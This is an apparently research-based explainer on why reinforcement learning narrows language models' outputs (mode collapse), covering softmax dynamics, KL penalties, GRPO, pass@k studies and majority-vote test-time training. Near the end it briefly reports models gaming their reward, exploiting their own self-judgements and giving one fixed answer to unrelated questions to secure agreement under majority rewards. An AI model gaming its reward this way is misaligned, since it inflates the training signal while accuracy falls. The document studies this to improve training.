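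Strictly proper scores also reward a model for using information that does not improve accuracy, such as the result of the other test. That test is positive for 44 of the patients with A or B, and its result never changes which condition is most likely. A positive result raises the chance of B to 45% and rules out C, while a negative result raises the chance of C to 18%. A model that updates its reported probabilities accordingly lowers its Brier loss from 0.54 to 0.51.

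## Why training settles on one answer when several are equally correct

Suppose a programming task has a common solution and an unusual one, and the checker accepts both. Before reinforcement learning, the model writes the common program on 30% of its tries and the unusual one on 10%, and the other 60% of its tries fail. Dropping either working program would not raise the reward, yet training often produces mode collapse, in which the model concentrates on one or a few answers even though others are equally correct.

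Dymetman describes the accuracy objective as flat over all the policies that give only valid answers. One of these policies is the reference model restricted to valid answers. It drops the failing programs and scales up the rest, so it writes the common program 75% of the time and the unusual one 25%, keeping the original 3 to 1 ratio. Of all the policies that never fail, it is the closest to the reference model, with a KL divergence of −log 0.4, or 0.92. The divergence is 1.06 for an even split, 1.20 for always writing the common program, and 2.30 for always writing the unusual one. But all four policies have an accuracy reward of 1, so the reward alone does not determine where training ends up.

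### How a small lead grows

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number z_i, called a logit, for each answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Raising z_i makes answer i more probable and every other answer less probable. The expected reward is Σ p_k r_k, and its slope with respect to z_i is

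p_i r_i − p_i Σ_k p_k r_k = p_i (r_i − average reward) = p_i × advantage of i

Gradient ascent in very small steps changes each logit at this rate. In the example, the average reward is 0.40, so the advantage is 0.60 for both correct programs and −0.40 for a failure. The common program's logit rises at 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 per unit of time, and the unusual program's at 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities is the difference between their logits, so it grows at

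(0.30 − 0.10) × 0.60 = 0.12

Suppose a model writes one of two correct programs three times as often as the other. Training reinforces each correct sample equally, so the more common program gets three times as much reinforcement in total. Its share of the samples then grows, which brings it still more reinforcement.

For two correct answers, the growth rate of the ratio between their probabilities is the difference between those probabilities times the chance of failure. As the model improves, the chance of failure shrinks and the growth slows. If we solve the equations for this example, the ratio eventually grows only with the square root of training time. Sinha and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but that would require the advantages to stay roughly constant, and the advantage of a correct answer falls to zero as the policy approaches perfect accuracy. The unusual program's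 probability still approaches zero, but much more slowly than exponential growth would imply.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) also finds that GRPO settles on whichever correct answer starts out most probable. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes little difference. With large groups, it multiplies all the rates by the same factor, which changes the speed of training but not the sequence of policies it passes through.

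### The same reward with a different kind of step

Sinha and colleagues state a different law in their abstract than in their theorem. According to the abstract, the log ratio between two answers changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards, so it would not change when both answers are correct. That law holds for another method, the natural gradient.

An ordinary gradient step measures its size by how much the logits change, while a natural-gradient step measures it by how much the probabilities change. For the simple softmax policy, this means dividing each logit's rate of change by p_i, which leaves only the advantage. The logits of both correct programs then rise at the same rate, 0.60, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 3 to 1. Training ends with probabilities of 75% and 25%, the same as those of the reference model restricted to correct programs.

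The table compares the two methods at equal levels of accuracy. It treats all the failing programs as a single output.

| Accuracy | Ordinary gradient: common / unusual | Natural gradient: common / unusual |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% / 10% | 30% / 10% |
| 90% | 80% / 10% | 67.5% / 22.5% |
| 99% | 95% / 4% | 74% / 25% |
| 99.9% | 98.6% / 1.3% | 75% / 25% |

With the ordinary gradient, the unusual program is no more common at 90% accuracy than it was at the start, and after that it declines. If the failures are spread over many different programs, each too rare for training to push down much, the unusual program declines more, falling to 2.4% by the time accuracy reaches 90%.

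In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) use the natural-gradient version to analyse GRPO and conclude that it preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers. Rad and colleagues predict a single winner from the same algorithm. The predictions differ because the two analyses make different assumptions about how an advantage changes an answer's probability, not because they assume different rewards. In the same natural-gradient framework, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also find that STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, eliminates all but one correct solution, while Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, pushes the correct ones towards equal probability.

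A real language model fits neither calculation exactly, because it has no separate logit for each complete program. It writes one token at a time using weights that all its outputs share, so reinforcing one program also changes the probability of others. A grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues is a little closer, because each outcome there also results from many small choices. Two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, then went to the first nearly 100% of the time, even with a bonus for varied choices. If all 42 paths had been equally likely, the first end point would have received 83% of the visits, so the number of paths does not fully explain the result.

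### What a KL penalty makes optimal

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, set the training process aside and ask which policy is best once there is a KL penalty. That policy again weights each reference-model probability by exp(reward/β), so for any two answers

log(p_1/p_2) = log(ref_1/ref_2) + (r_1 − r_2)/β

If both answers are correct, the last term is zero and the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them. It therefore writes the common program three times as often as the unusual one, whatever the value of β. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.04 cuts the best policy's failure rate from 1% to about one in 50 billion tries, but it doesn't change the unusual program's share of the successes.

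These are also the policies in the natural-gradient column of the table. After t units of time, natural-gradient training without a penalty reaches the policy that would be optimal with a penalty of strength 1/t.

GX-Chen and colleagues note that some versions of GRPO may in effect use a different penalty, the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. The best policy under that penalty fails far more often, about 2.4% of the time in this example at a β of 0.04, but it still keeps the two correct programs at a ratio of 3 to 1.

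Small differences in reward have a very large effect. If two answers are equally probable in the reference model and one earns 0.1 more, then at a β of 0.001 the best policy makes that answer e^100 (about 10^43) times as probable as the other. Guo and colleagues used this β for R1, and some training runs add 0.1 to the reward for correct formatting. In the programming example, the unusual program would become as probable as the common one if it earned 0.0011 more, and with a bonus of 0.1 it would replace the common program almost completely.

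GX-Chen and colleagues checked this relationship in a simulation with two good answers, one with a reward of 1.0 and the other with a reward of 0.75 but a higher probability in the reference model. The formula predicts that the best policy will switch from the second answer to the first when β falls below 0.132. The trained policies switched at a β between 0.15 and 0.10.

When the rewards are equal, the KL penalty favours variety only weakly. A policy that always writes the common program has a KL divergence 0.29 higher than the restricted reference model. At a β of 0.001, that difference lowers its score by 0.0003. A policy that keeps both programs but fails 0.03 percentage points more often would therefore score about the same as one that has dropped the unusual program.

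### When the model cannot keep both variety and accuracy

The restricted reference model may be hard for a language model to learn. To reproduce it, the language model has to adjust the probability of every token according to how likely the program is to work if it continues with that token, even halfway through an unusual program. Writing one memorised program is much easier, because the model only has to make one token very probable at each step.

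Dymetman argues that this difference causes collapse. If a model cannot represent the restricted reference model, keeping some variety may reduce accuracy. As β shrinks, any gain in accuracy eventually outweighs any increase in distance from the reference model, so the best available policy may repeat a few safe answers. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

The paper illustrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last digits match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The reference model can use both earlier digits when it chooses the last one, and about 35% of the sequences it generates are valid. The trained policy can use only the middle digit, so it chooses the last digit without access to the first.

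At a β of 0.2, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 made up 97% of the trained policy's output. At 0.1, 000 alone made up 97%, and at 0.01 it made up 99.6%. The restricted reference model gives about half its probability to the six valid sequences whose digits are not all the same. A policy of the same limited kind can spread its probability more widely, but the one that Dymetman fitted directly to the restricted reference model produced valid sequences only 39% of the time.

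The policy's limitations explain only part of this collapse. To be right every time, the policy must let the middle digit determine both the first and the last, so it can produce only three of the nine valid sequences, one for each middle digit. It could still always begin and end with 0 and vary the middle digit, giving 000, 010 and 020. That would be just as accurate as always writing 000 and closer to the reference model, so it would score higher at every β, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

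Dymetman reports a related failure even when the policy can use both earlier digits and so can represent the restricted reference model exactly. At small β, training that started from the reference model still collapsed, because the strong early push towards valid answers moved the policy to a single sequence first. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. These runs computed every gradient exactly, so sampling noise did not cause the collapse.

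Researchers disagree about how far this applies to large language models. GX-Chen and colleagues group foundation models with the flexible distributions that can closely match a target with many peaks. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that, for some language models and some simple checkers, no model that writes one token at a time can match the restricted reference model. Those proofs don't establish how much variety a large model loses on an ordinary programming task.

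### Chance in small groups

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few samples. If the model writes the common program 30% of the time and the unusual one 10%, about 41% of groups of eight samples contain the common program but not the unusual one, and only 4% contain the reverse. In that 41%, training reinforces the common program and has no sample of the unusual one to reinforce.

Chance can give one correct program a lead even when both start out equally likely. Suppose each has a probability of 45% and failures have the remaining 10%. A group of eight samples might contain five copies of the first program, two of the second and one failure. All seven correct samples have the same positive advantage, but more of them are copies of the first program, so its logit rises more and it becomes the likelier of the two in the next group. With the ordinary gradient, later updates tend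 to widen that lead. Groups in which every sample is correct change nothing, so this drift also slows as failures become rare.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that drift can eliminate one of the programs even when the average update keeps their ratio fixed. In their analysis, the random part of the update follows the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, which describes how a gene variant with no advantage can spread or die out by luck. The noise shrinks in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Nothing pulls the ratio back after a run of bad luck, and once the unusual program is very rare, the model almost never samples it, so it has little chance of recovering. In the simplest version of the genetic model, a variant's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share. By that rule, a program with a quarter of the successes would displace the other a quarter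 of the time.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO to a Pólya urn, which holds balls of two colours. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early luck has lasting effects because each draw makes the same colour more likely next time. The comparison explains why correct answers end up with unequal shares better than it explains why some disappear entirely. As the urn fills, each new ball matters less, and the shares settle at a random split in which both colours remain. Training with a fixed step size doesn't slow down in this way, except that updates shrink as wrong answers disappear.

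### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under expected reward and say that their equation holds regardless of KL penalties or entropy bonuses, "as long as the objective remains expected return". But adding a penalty changes the objective. In the softmax model, it replaces each reward r_i with

r_i − β log(p_i/ref_i)

With the penalty, an answer receives slightly less reward if its probability has risen relative to the reference model, and slightly more if it has fallen. The penalty has no effect until the policy moves away from the reference model, so at the first step the log ratio still grows at 0.12.

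When the ordinary-gradient policy has reached 99.9% accuracy, it writes the unusual program 1.3% of the time. Without a penalty, the log ratio is still growing at about 0.0010 per unit of time. A penalty with a β of 0.001 barely slows this growth, to 0.0009. With a β of 0.04, the log ratio shrinks at 0.0027, so the unusual program begins to recover. With exact gradients, a softmax policy and any positive β, the only resting point at which every answer keeps some probability is the optimum, where the ratio is 3 to 1. But a weak penalty may need far more training to get there than any real run provides. Elsewhere in the paper, Sinha and colleagues claim more modestly that penalties oppose and soften collapse, which fits these numbers better than "inevitable".

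An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many outputs, which changes the optimum. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar prove that a bonus of this kind gives a single best policy, in which every answer keeps some probability. With no other regularisation, equally rewarded answers end up equally likely, so the two programs would move from 3 to 1 towards an even split. But the bonus also rewards spreading probability over failing programs. If there were a million of these, the best policy would fail 96% of the time with a bonus of strength 0.1, and 0.1% of the time with a bonus half as strong.

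*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. This seems to contradict the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper because the two papers define collapse differently, though they use the same formula for the best policy. Suppose the reference model writes the unusual program once for every 10,000 copies of the common one. The best policy keeps that ratio. The first paper doesn't count this as collapse, because the unusual program's probability is above zero, but GX-Chen and colleagues do, because they require every high-reward answer to have a high probability. Their definition is more useful for a user who draws eight samples, since the unusual program would almost never be among them.

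The final abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* states that the KL-regularized objective produces mode collapse whatever algorithm optimises it. For equally correct answers, this is true only if the reference model already strongly favours one of them. If the reference model favours none of them, neither does the optimal policy, so any collapse must come from the training process or the model's limits.

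Collapse onto one answer therefore follows from the softmax equations if the policy takes ordinary gradient steps, one correct answer starts ahead, and the KL penalty is absent or too weak to act before training stops. Training preserves the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of correct answers if the penalty's weight, β, is above zero, the model can represent the best policy, and training reaches that policy. Language models can fail to meet these conditions even on a very easy task. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and rewarded either answer equally. They trained it with a KL penalty at several values of β and from several random starting points. In most runs, the model learned to give valid answers nearly every time, and in all but one it ended up giving only 1 or only 2.

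Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the likelier answer before training, as we would expect from both the softmax equations and the KL optimum. The others settled on 2, which isn't optimal for any value of β because the best policy never gives a higher probability to the answer that the reference model gives less often. In those runs, the training process itself must have eliminated the likelier answer.

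The grid and number tasks are artificial, but Sinha and colleagues also found limited variety on reasoning problems. They used GRPO with a KL penalty to train Gemma-3 4B, another small language model, on puzzles whose valid solutions were all known, such as working out which cause-and-effect diagrams fit a set of observations. Samples from the trained model covered 16% of the valid solutions on the cause-and-effect puzzles, 32% on puzzles about stacked blocks and 9.5% on puzzles about logical formulas. Because the experiment compares training methods with one another, it doesn't show which missing solutions were removed by training and which the model seldom produced in the first place.

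## What fine-tuning on reasoning problems does to rarely sampled solutions

Researchers test whether training removes solutions by sampling a model many times on each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. They compare pass@k at large k, because losing a rare solution barely changes pass@1.

### Better with one try, worse with hundreds

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared reference models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the reference models overtook them as k, the number of samples, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level mathematics and science questions, a reference model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage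 points at k = 128.

The researchers also followed Qwen2.5-7B as they trained it with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, with eight samples per problem and no KL penalty. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
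| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Over the last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4.

Using groups of 32 samples instead of eight slightly improved pass@k. Raising the trained model's temperature, which makes its choices more random, also helped slightly, but the model still scored below the reference model at large k. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This drop is hard to reconcile with the softmax equations, in which such a weak penalty has very little effect and slightly favours variety.

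### Which questions training gains and loses

Gains and losses can cancel out in an average, so Yue and colleagues also listed the problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, the reference model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the reference model had also solved. In a block of 51 programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the reference model had solved, and it solved one new problem.

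*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale, sampling between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per question in its main comparisons. One of the models tested was the second version of ProRL, made by training a small model for a long time after it had already learned from R1's solutions. Out of 3,404 questions, it solved 48 that its reference model never solved and failed on 175 that the reference model did solve. Two rounds of sampling from an unchanged model would also produce some gains and losses, but in roughly equal numbers.

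After training, the model failed on 175 of the 2,563 questions that the reference model had solved (6.8%) and solved 48 of the 841 that it had missed (5.7%). These rates are much closer than the counts because the reference model had solved far more questions than it had missed. Losses were smaller in larger models. Two models with 14 billion parameters each lost 23 questions out of 2,950, while one gained 8 and the other 16.

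Training usually made rare correct answers common. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, and both the trained model and the reference model reached 100% with 2,048 samples. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, training raised pass@1 from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 samples the reference model solved 40% of the questions and the trained model solved 30%.

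Pass@k can also miss a loss of variety. If two programs solve a problem and a model stops writing the unusual one, its score doesn't drop as long as it still writes the common one. The figures above show how many questions went from some correct answers to none, not how many correct solutions disappeared.

Fine-tuning on mathematics problems need not reduce coverage. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways, with DAPO (a variant of GRPO) and by imitating written solutions. On Minerva, the DAPO model had a higher pass@1 than the imitation-trained model, 40.8% against 36.0%. At k = 256, however, the imitation-trained model solved 66.9% of the questions, the reference model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.1%. The written solutions may contain methods the model would rarely have produced itself, whereas DAPO can reinforce only what the model samples.

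### Rare proofs of the same theorem

Formal theorem proving is a cleaner test, because a proof checker verifies every step and many different proofs of a theorem can pass. He, Fried and Welleck (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025) used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in the formal language Lean, with about 9,600 theorems, 32 samples per theorem and a β of 0.02. On 200 other theorems, training substantially raised pass@k for k up to 16, but at the largest values of k, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the reference model.

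The researchers then looked at the correct proofs sampled for the first 800 training problems. They ranked each problem's samples by probability under the reference model and checked whether training had made each correct proof more probable. Training was much more likely to raise the probability of proofs that were already probable, and it almost never raised the probability of the least probable ones. The researchers call this rank bias.

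Rank bias matters most at large k. If training raised every success probability by a fifth, a theorem that the model proves once in eight tries would go from 12.5% to 15% at pass@1, but its pass@512 is already almost 100%. A theorem it proves once in 512 tries would barely change at pass@1, while its pass@512 would rise from 63% to 70%. A model therefore improves at k = 512 mainly by making solutions with a probability near 1/512 more likely, and these are the ones GRPO neglected.

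He, Fried and Welleck point out that GRPO's objective does not explain this bias. Raising a rare proof's probability by 20% counts as much as raising a common proof's by 20%, and takes less probability away from other outputs. They suspect the optimiser causes it, and found the same bias in a toy problem with 128 possible actions. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead derives the loss of variety from a "selection bias" and a "reinforcement bias" in the training.

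Taking two or three gradient steps on each batch instead of one improved pass@k at large k. The first step can push the probable proofs to GRPO's clipping limit, so that later steps act on the rare ones. The extra steps also lengthened training, and taking four made it unstable. Setting the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.10, without other changes, stopped the decline at large k but improved little on the reference model. A reward that favoured less likely correct proofs reversed the rank bias.

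### Lone correct answers and lucky guesses

GRPO's division by the standard deviation seems to work against rank bias. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, calculate that a single correct answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87. In a group with eight correct answers, each gets 1. Without the division, the two advantages would be 0.94 and 0.50, so the division roughly doubles the ratio between them.

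Both effects can occur at once because the division acts across questions, giving more weight to those on which success is rare, while rank bias concerns correct answers to the same question. Those answers all get the same advantage, however rare each one is.

Some of the extra weight goes to answers that are correct by luck. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question with four options reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time and guesses at random otherwise. It is right 32.5% of the time, but less than a third of its correct answers come from reasoning, and GRPO reinforces the lucky guesses just as strongly.

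Wang and colleagues estimate that 55.95% of the problems in MATH, a widely used training set, have answers from a limited range, such as whole numbers between −100 and 100. That figure overstates the danger of rewarding lucky guesses, because by their estimates a blind guess would be right only about 1.5% of the time across the whole set. For the quarter of problems whose answers lie between −10 and 10, the rate is 4.8%. If a model guessed blindly on one of these, 54% of groups of 16 attempts would still contain at least one correct guess for GRPO to amplify.

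SignBalance, an alternative to GRPO, gives every correct answer the same weight. With a model of half a billion parameters, it raised the average score on four benchmarks with a limited set of possible answers from 38.5% under GRPO to 43.1%, but made almost no difference on four with open answers. DAPO, which changes the clipping and sampling, reached 42.8% on the limited-answer benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't establish that lucky guesses caused GRPO's lower score.

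Luck also affects pass@k when k is very large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 8,192 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 99.97% of the time. Wu and colleagues found that, with that many samples on the 2024 AIME, the reference model solved 28 of the 30 problems and the first ProRL model solved 25. Neither was guessing uniformly, since that would almost certainly have solved all 30. But a model whose wrong answers vary more will hit the right number by accident more often, which favours the reference model. Across the benchmarks, ProRL's training cut the entropy of the final answers, a measure of how spread out they are, from 1.30 to 0.66.

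Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest questions the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The reference model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the reference model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. They also removed 12 AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the curves still crossed. The same crossing occurs with programs and Lean proofs, where a guess almost never passes. Lucky guesses probably inflate the reference models' lead on some mathematics tests, but they don't account for all of it.

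### When trained models keep their lead

Some trained models do better than their reference models even at large k. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with Reinforce++ scored slightly higher than the reference model at pass@256 on all three problem sets. On the new competition problems, for example, it scored 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the reference model. He, Fried and Welleck tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which DeepSeek had trained with GRPO, on a standard set of formal theorems. It proved 51.2% of them within 128 tries, compared with 49.2% for its reference model.

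A clearer gain came from Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without long reasoning. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained it in the mode without long reasoning. GRPO improved pass@k at every k up to 64. On the MATH test problems, the trained model reached 93.9% at pass@1 and 98.2% at pass@64, close to the 94.5% and 97.8% that the untrained model achieves with long reasoning. The model already had this ability before training but seldom used it when answering without long reasoning.

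ProRL offers the best evidence of new solutions after long training. Its first version stayed ahead on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of samples tested. Its second version gained 48 questions, 39 of them outside mathematics, but lost 113 outside mathematics. Wu and colleagues note that some other researchers think training mainly reinforces existing answers where the reference model is already well trained, as in mathematics, and can add more elsewhere. ProRL's method also differs from that of the simpler runs. It keeps a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model, loosens the clipping rule, and skips groups in which every answer earns the same reward. Nobody has isolated which of these matters.

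Longer training isn't enough on its own. Wu and colleagues compared another small model's results on Olympiad problems before and during a DAPO run. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 problems it couldn't solve before training and lost 22 it could. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%.

These results suggest that when the reference model can already solve most of the problems given enough samples, long training on an accuracy reward tends to make it stop solving a few percent of them. Training can also add solutions when the model has an ability that its samples don't show, or when the task is unlike those it was trained on, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the reference model.

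### Penalising only the wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues separated the two halves of the accuracy reward by training one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only by rewarding correct answers and another only by penalising wrong ones. The first copy improved at pass@1 but scored below the reference model for k above 8. The second improved at pass@1 by about as much as ordinary training did, and at k = 256 it matched or beat the reference model, while GRPO generally scored below it.

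The programming task from the softmax equations illustrates their explanation. In that task, the model writes the common program 30% of the time, the unusual one 10%, and a failing one 60%. The table shows how one sample changes the logits.

| Sample and reward | Common program | Unusual program | Failing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common program, rewarded | +0.70 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| Unusual program, rewarded | −0.30 | +0.90 | −0.60 |
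| Failing program, penalised | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.40 |

Suppose a model can solve a problem with two programs, one it samples often and one it samples rarely. Rewarding the common program lowers the probability of every other program, including the rare one that also works. Penalising a program that fails raises the probabilities of both working programs in proportion to their current values.

On average, though, both methods raise the common program's logit by 0.18 and the unusual one's by 0.06, when the rows are weighted by how often each sample occurs. The averages must match because making correct answers more likely is the same goal as making wrong answers less likely. The methods differ in how much the result depends on which programs the model happens to sample. With rewards only, the unusual program gains when the model samples it and loses whenever the model samples the common one,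 whereas with penalties only, it gains a little from every failure, whether or not the model has just written it.

Once every sample is correct, penalties stop, but rewards keep reinforcing whichever program is sampled, so chance can still eliminate one of the correct programs. Penalising failures removes much of the random drift, but in the softmax model it still favours the common program on average.

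When rewards are graded, GRPO can give a wrong answer with partial credit a positive advantage if the other answers in its group score lower. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that prevents this, so the model learns mainly from penalties. The paper finds that the model then concentrates less on a few answers.

### When the reward is the majority answer

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, a way to train on problems that have no answer key. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer is used as the label, and each sample earns a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't.

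Suppose a model answers a problem with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only B is correct. A typical group of ten samples contains six As, three Bs and one C. If GRPO rewards matches with the true answer, each B gets an advantage of +1.53 and every other sample gets −0.65. If it rewards matches with the majority answer instead, each A gets +0.82, while each B and the C get −1.22, so training penalizes each correct sample as heavily as the incorrect C.

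The next vote is then more lopsided. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show that under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy in each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and training reaches the best policy every time, A rises from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds, while B falls from 30% to 15%, 6% and 2%. Real updates go only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. The researchers prove that if the majority answer never changes and each round raises its probability, the policy ends up giving only that answer.

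Taking more samples makes the vote wrong more often. B wins outright in about 12% of groups with eight samples, but in only about 0.4% of groups with 64. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines when a finite vote can be trusted, which varies from prompt to prompt.

Rewarding the majority answer can still help, because the majority is often right, and even a wrong vote can produce mostly correct rewards. For example, if the most common answer is wrong and makes up 10% of the samples, the correct answer makes up 5%, and the other 85% are various wrong answers, then those 85% correctly earn 0. *TTRL* reports that trained models can become more accurate than the original model's majority vote.

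### Where majority rewards work and where they collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once rewarding it for matching the true answer and once for matching the majority answer among its own samples. At first, training on the majority reward worked as well or better on three competition benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising, because the model's samples increasingly agreed on wrong answers. The researchers varied the temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting, and even the most stable runs collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

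The stability of training depended heavily on the amount of data. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. Training on the 40 problems of one competition also stayed stable and improved results on that competition and another. The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without much changing its behaviour elsewhere. In one experiment, they chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME still improved, though this doesn't make the model's answers to those 32 problems right.

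Results also depend on the starting model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried majority rewards with 1,024 training problems. Only models with extra training on mathematical text improved. Qwen2.5-3B gained for a while on science questions, but after 500 steps it collapsed towards a single output. Llama-3.2-3B also failed until the researchers fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, and it did even better when they first trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

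In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues used an answer key but replaced the correct answer to some problems with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is the answer a majority vote would reward when the majority is wrong. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the answers were wrong, while Llama models got worse once half were. Variety in the samples did not predict which models would still improve. The Llama models gave more varied responses than the Qwen models, but the Llama models' reasoning in mathematics often failed to support their answers.

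### Scoring the whole vote

A natural fix is to give each answer partial credit equal to its share of the votes. This is a distributional reward, one that depends on the whole distribution of answers. In the example, A would get 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, for an average of 0.46 across the samples. Before GRPO's division, the advantages are +0.14 for A, −0.16 for B and −0.36 for C. Training penalizes B less than C but still pushes it down. Vote shares alone cannot prevent the suppression of a correct minority answer, because they do not distinguish it from a wrong one.

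Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, also base the reward on the model's uncertainty. They divide each answer's votes by the average entropy of the tokens in the samples that reached it, then rescale the results to add up to 1. If the entropy is 0.6 for A and C but 0.2 for B, the rewards become 0.38 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.06 for C, so B, the correct minority answer, gets the largest reward. Their method, DARE, also gives a bonus to uncommon answers with low entropy and discards answers with very small shares.

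When the entropies are equal, however, DARE's bonus can't lift B above A. The method depends on correct minority answers tending to have low uncertainty, a pattern Du and colleagues report observing. If a model is confidently wrong, the bonus would favor the wrong answer. In their tests on five benchmarks, DARE raised average accuracy from 41.5% with majority rewards to 44.2% for one small model, and from 48.6% to 50.6% for another.

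Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, address a different failure. They found that models trained with majority rewards eventually gave the same final answer to whole batches of unrelated questions, which guarantees agreement. Their method uses vote shares as the reward but trains only on the reasoning tokens, not on the final answer. Training became stable, and average scores on all three models tested came within 0.7 points of those from training with true answers. The method beat the best majority-voting checkpoint by 2.6 points on Qwen3-1.7B but by only 0.3 on Llama-3.2-3B. In the example, reasoning that leads to A would still get twice the reward of reasoning that leads to B.

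Other proposals add evidence from outside the vote or act on the vote more cautiously. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers, so that a popular but wrong answer can lose its lead. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and marks some answers as wrong so that training can steer the model away from them.

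A model can sometimes check its own solutions when checking is easier than solving. He, Zuo and colleagues tried this on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding an expression that works is hard, but evaluating one is simple. The model's judgements of its own solutions served as the reward. Around training step 200, these judgements became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising.

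## Ties and split human opinion

A language model can act as a judge that decides which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers use these judgments to compare models and to supply rewards in training. Suppose 100 people compare two responses, and 40 prefer A, 35 prefer B and 25 call it a tie. If the judge receives a reward of 1 for matching a randomly chosen person and 0 otherwise, its average reward is 0.40 for answering "A", 0.35 for "B" and 0.25 for "tie". The policy that maximizes reward always answers "A" on this pair and never "tie", although 60 of the 100 people did not choose A.

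Under this reward, "tie" is the best verdict only if it gets more votes than either A or B. When A and B have equal support, it needs more than a third of the votes.

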